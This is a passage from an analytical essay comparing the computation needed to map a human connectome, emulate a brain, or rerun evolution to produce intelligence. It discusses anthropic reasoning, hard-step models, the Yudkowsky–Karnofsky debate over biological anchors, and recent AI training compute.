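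At a brain's efficiency, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would need 2 × 10^11 watts, less than two millionths of the sunlight the Earth receives, so sunlight gives no reason to lower her estimate. Shulman and Bostrom's total with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons is 4 × 10^47 FLOP, twice what brains could have performed with all the sunlight of a billion years. Their total must therefore be the computation needed to simulate the neurons, not the computation the neurons performed.

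A simulation of evolution could use more energy than nature did. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, estimates that simulating a simple robot with a neural network the size of *C. elegans*'s takes about 9 joules an hour. A living animal weighing one milligram uses about a 2,000th of that, and *C. elegans* is much lighter. Simulating 10^21 of these robots at once would take 2.5 × 10^18 watts, about 20 times as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun. More efficient chips would reduce this, but no physical law guarantees that a simulation will use as little energy as the original.

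Winfield also estimated the energy needed to evolve a human-level AI. He allows 10^17 joules to simulate and test one creature with a brain as complex as a human's, then multiplies by a million to cover population size, generations, other species and failed runs. The total is about 200 times the world's energy use in 2010. He calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is small compared with the 10^21 worms alive at any moment.

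### Whether evolution would succeed again

All these totals are for a single run of evolution, the one that produced intelligence on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could tell how likely that success was. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, which is an observation selection effect. If success is rare, a programmer who repeats the same amount of evolution will almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

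Philosophers disagree about what observers in this position should infer. To compare two principles, Shulman and Bostrom use a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. People who don't know their room number should then consider heads and tails equally likely. If they learn they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should favour heads by 100 to 1, since everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% after tails.

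The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that existing at all is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before learning their room number, people should favour tails by 100 to 1. Learning that they are in the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, making the odds even.

The two principles give very different answers about evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, the existence of humans is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because all such beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, whether success was common or rare. SIA strongly favours easy evolution, because it would produce far more observers. The factor in favour of easy evolution would be around 10^1000, so even contrary evidence with odds of a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter.

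SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence appeared quickly and everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took over four billion years, with no sign of aliens. Some people find it suspicious that SIA settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Another strange consequence of SIA is that anyone who starts with any probability above zero that the universe contains infinitely many observers like themselves must end up certain of it.

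Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the principles. SSA is less favourable for anyone hoping to rerun evolution, so it matters whether other evidence about evolution can help their case.

### Clever animals outside the human line

Under SSA, a trait that observers don't need is still informative. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then favours 100% by a hundred to one, because observers could easily have evolved without it.

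The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that are not human ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, which separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, make hooks to reach food. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Biologists use the term convergent evolution when the same ability evolves independently several times.

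Shulman lists three ways to read this. Evolution may not need much luck to get from a simple nervous system to human intelligence. The step from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence may instead be very unlikely. Or the luck may have come earlier, in a common ancestor whose nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

The last possibility is hard to rule out. Nervous systems appear only once in the record Shulman and Bostrom discuss, so their evolution could have been arbitrarily unlikely. They compare this with eyes, which evolved many times but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes. The common ancestor already had these, so the many kinds of eye are not fully independent successes. Octopus intelligence could likewise depend on some unnoticed inherited feature.

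The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from evolving. Humans have already driven many species to extinction.

### Hard steps

Another kind of evidence is how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the time it typically takes on a planet like Earth is unknown, and that there is no reason for it to be close to the roughly 5.5 billion years that Earth can support life. If the typical time were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in Earth's history, but it took over four billion years. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably much longer than Earth's habitable life, so most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

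The same model limits how many unlikely events there can have been. A hard step in this model is an evolutionary change that would normally take longer than a planet's habitable life. The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with a burglar who has one hour to open several locks by trial and error. Some locks normally take minutes and others 100 hours. In successful burglaries, the hard locks all take about the same time, since any that took longer would have used up the hour. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

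Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so evolution finished in the first 80% of the time available. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of completing n hard steps rises with the nth power of the time allowed. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that finish as early as Earth is therefore

0.8^n.

This is 21% for seven steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson, and about 1% for 20 steps. The timing is therefore evidence against a long series of lucky accidents.

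Erdil used the same relationship to estimate how much more computation a rerun would need. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he started from a model by Hanson in which about one in 10^20 planets produces a civilisation that expands through space. Simulating 10^20 planets in parallel would multiply the total computation by 10^20. Running one planet for longer takes much less, because the chance of success rises with the nth power of time. To raise a chance of 10^-20 to roughly even odds, the run has to be about 10^(20/n) times as long.

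| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10^20 times |
| 3 | 51% | 5 million times |
| 6 | 26% | 2,000 times |
| 12 | 7% | 50 times |

Hanson estimates six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's estimate to at most 10^47 FLOP. The table shows that this argument is awkward, because Earth's early finish favours a small number of hard steps, and those cases need the largest correction.

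The correction may also be too large. Some intelligent species may never expand through space, so intelligence could arise on more than one in 10^20 planets. A programmer can skip any hard step that came before nervous systems, such as the origin of life.

Erdil also suggested that no correction may be necessary. If hard steps are spread evenly through Earth's history, the last one should have happened around 300 million years ago, but the abilities that distinguish humans developed within the past 10 million years. That conclusion seems too strong because, although the model makes it unlikely that two hard steps came close together, intelligent observers might appear soon after the last one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step since humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago.

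Most of the difficulty of designing a mind could still lie in a single evolutionary step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a scenario in which intelligence has two parts, one that natural selection can improve gradually and one that it can hardly ever produce. Animals make do with a crude substitute for the second part for a long time, until an extremely lucky change supplies the real thing and ordinary selection resumes. In that case, the intelligence of crows and octopuses would provide no evidence about that step.

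### How much effort evolution wasted

Environments and luck can only add to the effort a rerun would take. The main reason to expect it to take less is that natural selection is a poor way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for this. Much of natural selection acts on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often doesn't favor it, especially in an animal likely to die before it has learned much. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the result of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one.

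Programmers could avoid most of this. They could reward intelligence directly, set tests that gradually become harder, and change the rules if the population stops improving. Shulman and Bostrom write that the reduction in computation "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". They give such a wide range because they found no basis for an estimate. They suggest that rerunning evolution might require a reduction of as many as 30 orders of magnitude to become practical.

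The largest saving can't apply to the smaller totals. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off 3 × 10^41 FLOP leaves 3 × 10^16, which a brain at Carlsmith's rate would take 30 seconds to perform. That is too little computation for a search to test many candidate minds. The same saving applied to the total for the most detailed neuron model, 4 × 10^51 FLOP, leaves 4 × 10^26, which is at least conceivable. The saving and the original count can't be chosen independently, because a high count may include detail that a programmer would leave out.

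Gradient descent, which is used to train modern AI, is one way to do better than mutation. It calculates how a small change to each of a network's adjustable values would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the values to reduce that error. As with fitting a brain model, each calculation takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. Getting the same information by trial and error would mean changing one value at a time and rerunning the network after each change. For a network with a billion values, that takes a billion runs instead of the equivalent of three, a difference of 8.5 orders of magnitude.

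That number can't simply be subtracted from the evolution estimates. A population can improve without information about the effect of every possible change, so the practical gap may be much smaller. Gradient descent also needs an error that changes smoothly, which survival often does not provide. Evolution adjusted the genes that guide how a brain grows and learns, rather than individual synapses, which changed during each animal's life.

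Lin argues that searching more cleverly might not be enough, because programmers must first decide which designs to search. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, she points out that brains have more complicated connections than the neural networks of 2020 and can change their structure during life. A search that left out an essential feature of brains would fail however long it ran, and one that allowed every possible design might be too large to finish. She suggests bounding the effort by working out how long it would take to try every design in a suitable set, but nobody knows how to define that set.

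In a discussion of Lin's 2022 essay, *a review of the bio anchors report*, a commenter said that she and Cotra had different intuitions about whether the brain has some crucial ingredient that is outside the space of current algorithms and that an imitation of evolution would also miss. The commenter said Lin thought this was about 50% likely and Cotra would say 10%, and considered even 5% generous. Lin agreed with this description and said she would like to see more work on estimating the probability.

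### Whether the count can date anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, thinks correcting these numbers is a waste of time. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), his critique of Cotra's forecast, is mostly a series of imaginary conversations. In one, set around 2006, a character estimates evolution's computation at about 10^43 operations and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers can use 20 watts. People see the mistake in that case because they know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people overlook this only because they don't know how a brain uses it or how the first human-level AI would.

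Yudkowsky says that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power has a reliable graph. As knowledge grows, the computing power required falls, and AI arrives when the available computing power is enough. The amount evolution used is one data point, for a process that started with no knowledge.

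Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's estimates are useful as limits and were not meant to identify the exact requirement. He had made the same point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If people can afford a wasteful method that works, they will probably have built the AI by then, either with that method or with a cheaper one. The possibility of better methods is therefore a reason to expect AI earlier than the limit, and doesn't make the limit wrong.

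Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. Such a limit assumes the wasteful method would work at all, and he doubted that larger versions of the language models of the time would get much beyond GPT-3 (2020). Karnofsky thought something close to existing methods was a strong contender. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning by 2026, which supports Karnofsky. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Either way, AI would come sooner than Cotra predicted, and Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right about that.

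Yudkowsky's doubt has less force against the evolution estimate than against the estimates based on neural networks, because evolution has already produced human intelligence once. But 10^41 FLOP is a real upper limit only if a rerun of evolution that size would succeed, given a suitable world and no extraordinary luck. If the rerun needed a million times more computation, reaching the limit would take about 11 more years at the growth rate Cotra expected for effective computing, or about six at the rate Alexander reports. Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's estimates should not change the mind of anyone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

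## The three estimates in common units

All three routes use computation, so they can be compared by the total FLOP each requires. The evolution estimates are already totals, but the emulation estimates are in FLOP per second and must be multiplied by a running time. The table uses 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, which is long enough for a person to grow up and learn a profession. For a connectome, the table counts the computation needed to segment the images.

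| Estimate | Assumptions | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome, segmentation only | 1.2 million mm³ at 2.9 × 10^21 to 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP per mm³ | 3 × 10^27 – 3 × 10^29 |
| Emulation, 2025 recalculation | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 3 × 10^25 – 3 × 10^26 |
| Emulation, level 4 (spiking neurons) | 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^27 |
| Emulation, level 5 (electrophysiology) | 10^22 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^31 (10^30 with the roadmap's arithmetic corrected) |
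| Emulation, level 6 (small molecules) | 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^34 |
| Emulation, level 9 (locations of protein complexes) | 10^30 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^39 |
| Emulation, level 10 (single molecules) | 10^43 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^52 |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s for 3.2 × 10^16 seconds | 3 × 10^41 |
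| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | the same at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron | 3 × 10^44 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | the same at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron | 4 × 10^47 |

Most participants in the roadmap's 2007 workshop expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Cotra's total for evolution exceeds the computation for 32 years of emulation at those levels by 14, 10 and 7 orders of magnitude respectively. The gaps are larger with Shulman and Bostrom's inputs. The computation for mapping a connectome falls within the emulation range, since segmenting the images of one brain could take up to 300 times as much computation as running a spiking emulation of it for 32 years.

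Emulation requires more computation than Cotra's total only at level 10, where it has to represent single molecules. It is 11 orders of magnitude above her total at that level, and still two below it at level 9. The ranges could also meet if programmers found a way to search that took much less computation than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom mention possible reductions of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 would leave Cotra's total above all three of the workshop's levels, and a reduction of 10 would bring it down to level 5. A reduction of 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which is too little for a believable search.

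The choice of 32 years matters less than it may seem. Running the emulation for one day would lower its totals by four orders of magnitude, and running it for a thousand years would raise them by one and a half.

A more serious problem is that the evolution total is the cost of finding a mind, while the emulation total is the cost of running one. The closest equivalent for an emulation is the computation needed before it first works, which includes segmenting the scan and fitting the unknown values. Fitting a model to two hours of recordings, as estimated earlier, takes about as much computation as running it for 10^7 seconds, which is 10^25 FLOP at level 4 and 10^32 at level 6. Even the larger of these is nine orders of magnitude below Cotra's total. (Nobody can yet make such recordings in a human, so this covers only the computing.)

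The conversion to FLOP also rests on assumptions that are hard to test. Ahuja and Schmidt say the evolution estimate assumes that nervous system activity measures what it took to develop human intelligence, and that FLOP are a reasonable way to express that activity. They call the conversion from FLOP to intelligence "abstract and weird".

### Shared inputs

The estimates for emulation and evolution are not independent, because Shulman and Bostrom took their computation per neuron from the 2008 roadmap, which Bostrom had written with Sandberg. If the roadmap's neuron models use a thousand times too much computation, both totals are a thousand times too high and the ratio between them is unchanged. For the same reason, agreement between the two totals would have been weak evidence that either was right.

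Counting only neurons and time removes the shared factor:

- emulation: 86 billion neurons × 10^9 seconds ≈ 9 × 10^19 neuron-seconds
- evolution: 1.1 to 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years ≈ 3.5 × 10^39 to 2 × 10^40 neuron-seconds

Simulating evolution therefore takes about 20 orders of magnitude more computation if every neuron requires the same amount. A human neuron has roughly 50 to 500 times as many synapses as a worm neuron, so if computation scales with the number of synapses, the gap is between 17 and 19 orders of magnitude.

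Cotra's total and the roadmap's level 4 are 14 orders of magnitude apart, but they use different allowances for each synapse. Cotra allows about one operation per synapse per second, while level 4 allows a thousand. Giving both the same allowance adds three orders and brings the gap to 17.

A need for more detail would not necessarily bring the totals for emulation and evolution closer together. If simulated neurons work properly only when their molecules are simulated too, a rerun of evolution would presumably need the same detail in its animals' neurons, and its total would also rise. The totals meet near level 10 only if copying a particular brain takes far more detail than evolving a new one. That could be true, because a copy has to reproduce the parts that the original brain uses, while evolution can build a mind from whatever parts the programmers provide.

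Other estimates share sources too. Most published cost estimates for proofreading a mouse brain go back to Wellcome's 2023 report. Cotra took her figure for the human brain from Carlsmith.

Brain emulation is also a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and they thank Sandberg, Collins, Payne, Januszewski, Jain, Simeon and Mineault for their help. Consulting these people probably made the 2025 survey more accurate, but the survey's agreement with their own papers adds little confirmation. Forecasters also borrow from one another. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey by Clarke and McCaffary in which Cotra's report was the second most cited basis for views on when transformative AI will arrive, after respondents' own reasoning.

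### Each route against its scarcest resource

Mapping a connectome mostly takes storage, microscope time and labour, which FLOP don't measure. The table compares how much each route needs of its main resource with the supply of that resource.

| Route | Needed for a human brain | Supply | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome, storage | 2.4 zettabytes, or 19 exabytes compressed | about 16 zettabytes worldwide in 2025 | 15% of the supply, or 0.1% compressed |
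| Connectome, microscopes | 190,000 machine-years | perhaps 100 fast electron microscopes | 1,900 years of work |
| Connectome, proofreading | 1.5 million person-years, with PATHFINDER's full gain | at most about 5,000 people in emulation and overlapping fields | 300 years of work |
| Emulation, level 4 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the largest AI data centre | less than 0.1% of the supply |
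| Emulation, level 5 | 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s | the same data centre | 0.7 to 7 times the supply |
| Emulation, level 6 | 10^25 FLOP/s | the same data centre | 7,000 times the supply |
| Evolution, Cotra's total in one year | 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s | the same data centre | 2 trillion times the supply |

Storage is the easiest of the connectome's requirements to meet, if the project compresses its images. The number of microscopes is a guess, probably a generous one, because only a handful of facilities own several fast machines. The number of people comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. A project could train proofreaders from outside the field, but finishing in ten years would still take 150,000 of them.

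The data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its capacity in November 2026 at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), from August, equates 1.1 million H100s with 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, 1.5 million H100s perform 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.5 × 10^21 of the 16-bit operations assumed in the table. Brain simulations often use 32 or 64 bits, at which AI chips are slower still.

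Colossus 2 nominally has enough processing capacity for 1,500 human emulations at level 4, but only enough memory for about 21. It had about 440,000 chips in August. Scaling that number up to November's capacity, and allowing 288 gigabytes per chip, gives 170 petabytes of memory, and the roadmap's level 4 needs 8 petabytes per brain. Existing simulation programs also leave processors idle most of the time. Judging by the capacity that the Fudan simulation actually used, Colossus 2's processors could run 15 to 150 emulations in real time.

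The largest data centre has about the computing capacity needed for a level 5 emulation, but only by the roadmap's count of operations. If a human emulation needed as much capacity per neuron as the detailed mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, it would require about 10^23 FLOP/s, 80 times what Colossus 2 has.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a single site would reach the 10^25 FLOP/s needed for level 6 in about seven and a half years. But at Colossus 2's efficiency, that site would draw roughly 8,600 gigawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity consumption, so chips would have to become far more efficient first.

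Colossus 2 would need two trillion years to perform the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate. A machine that performed them in one year at the same efficiency would use about 20,000 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

### Which factors carry the uncertainty

Each route has a few factors that account for most of the spread in its estimates.

| Route | Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude | Could research narrow it? |
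|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | proofreading time per neuron | 0.5 to 40 hours | 1.9 | yes, by finishing a larger part of a mouse brain |
| Connectome | gain from newer tracing software | none to 84-fold | 1.9 | yes, by testing it on varied tissue |
| Connectome | microscope time | 11,400 to 1.05 million machine-years | 2.0 | yes, by running new microscopes on large samples |
| Emulation | level of detail | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | 7 | yes, in small animals first |
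| Emulation | capacity lost to idle processors | none to 1,000-fold | 3 | yes, through better software |
| Evolution | savings from a directed search | 10^5-fold to 10^25-fold | 20 | only in part |
| Evolution | computation per neuron | 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s | 10 | yes, with the same experiments as for emulation |
| Evolution | detail of the simulated world | negligible to 50 million times Cotra's total | 8 | in part, by evolving simple creatures in worlds of varying richness |

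The table leaves out some more extreme estimates. It covers only levels of detail 4 to 6, and its highest estimate for the simulated world is one *Minecraft* machine per worm, 11 orders of magnitude below the 10^60 FLOP estimated for simulating every atom. Some of the values it includes are much less plausible than others, but the ranges still show where research would help most. If the factors are independent, the square-root rule for combining errors gives a total uncertainty of 7.6 orders of magnitude for emulation. Knowing the level of detail would reduce this to 3, whereas knowing exactly how efficient future software will be would reduce it only to 7.

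For a connectome, the two labour factors combine to 2.7 orders of magnitude. Mapping a connectome is by far the best-understood route, and ordinary engineering projects can measure all of its main factors.

The combined spread of the three evolution factors is about 24 orders of magnitude. Knowing the correct amount of computation per neuron would reduce it to 21. The number of animals and the length of history together add only 0.8 of an order, too little to affect the result. The rule for combining the factors probably overstates the spread, because a very detailed neuron model leaves more waste for programmers to remove, so a high computation count tends to go with a large saving. But the table also omits luck. Erdil's correction for hard steps adds as many as six orders, and if Earth's success was extremely rare, the true correction could be far larger.

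Evolution almost certainly performed far more computation than a human emulation needs at levels 4 to 6. It is less certain that programmers would need more computation to evolve a mind than to emulate one, because the computation they could save relative to natural evolution is larger than the gap between the two estimates.

The level of detail is the most useful factor to investigate because it affects two of the routes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same worm, fish or fly and test which details a faithful model needs. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a similar approach from the writer Nick Szabo, who argued that anyone designing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

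### Compared with training an AI

The largest known AI training run produced Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That much computation could run a level 4 emulation for 16 years. Cotra's total for evolution is 2 × 10^14 times larger.

Some newer models may have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch's indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have an estimate.

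Other leading models used less. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning after initial training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" models.

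A training run of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP uses as much computation as a brain would perform in about 3,000 to 30,000 years at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 100 to 1,000 times as much as a brain performs in 32 years, but 14 or 15 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

The resulting systems can do demanding professional work. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without human help for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests into one score. The top score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

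In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered emulation more predictable than AI because emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. AI has since moved beyond narrow programs, but there is still no accepted emulation of even C. elegans, a worm with 302 neurons.

### Evolution as an upper bound

People who, like Karnofsky, treat the evolution estimate as an upper limit can cite recent AI systems as support, because these do specialists' work with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt thought Cotra's report was less informative than it had been two years earlier, because forecasters could extrapolate from the progress of real systems. On this view, the evolution estimate is a valid upper limit but too high to be very useful.

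One reason for doubt is that the limit applies to human-level or transformative AI, and people disagree about whether the systems of 2026 qualify. Someone who shares Lin's suspicion that brains have a crucial ingredient that current algorithms lack can accept everything these systems do and still expect them to stall. This view has become harder to defend as AI has become more capable, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP does not refute it.

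Another objection is that language models learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Engineers therefore had an easier job than evolution did, so it is misleading to say they have beaten it by 14 or 15 orders of magnitude. The objection barely weakens the upper limit, though, because engineers will have that text whatever method they use.

Yudkowsky objected that the estimate cannot be used to predict dates, and the recent figures support this objection. McCandlish said that the amount of computation is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than outsiders expect, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs barely grow. His view is close to Yudkowsky's claim that the computation required falls as knowledge grows.

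The limit itself remains far out of reach. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, growing from Grok 4's total to 10^41 FLOP would take about 20 years. But training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and 20 more years of that would multiply them about 100 billion times. If spending stayed constant, growth would have to come from cheaper chips. Their performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years, close to the slower of the roadmap's two price trends. At that rate, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take about 83 years, so the limit matters mainly to people who expect current methods to fail.
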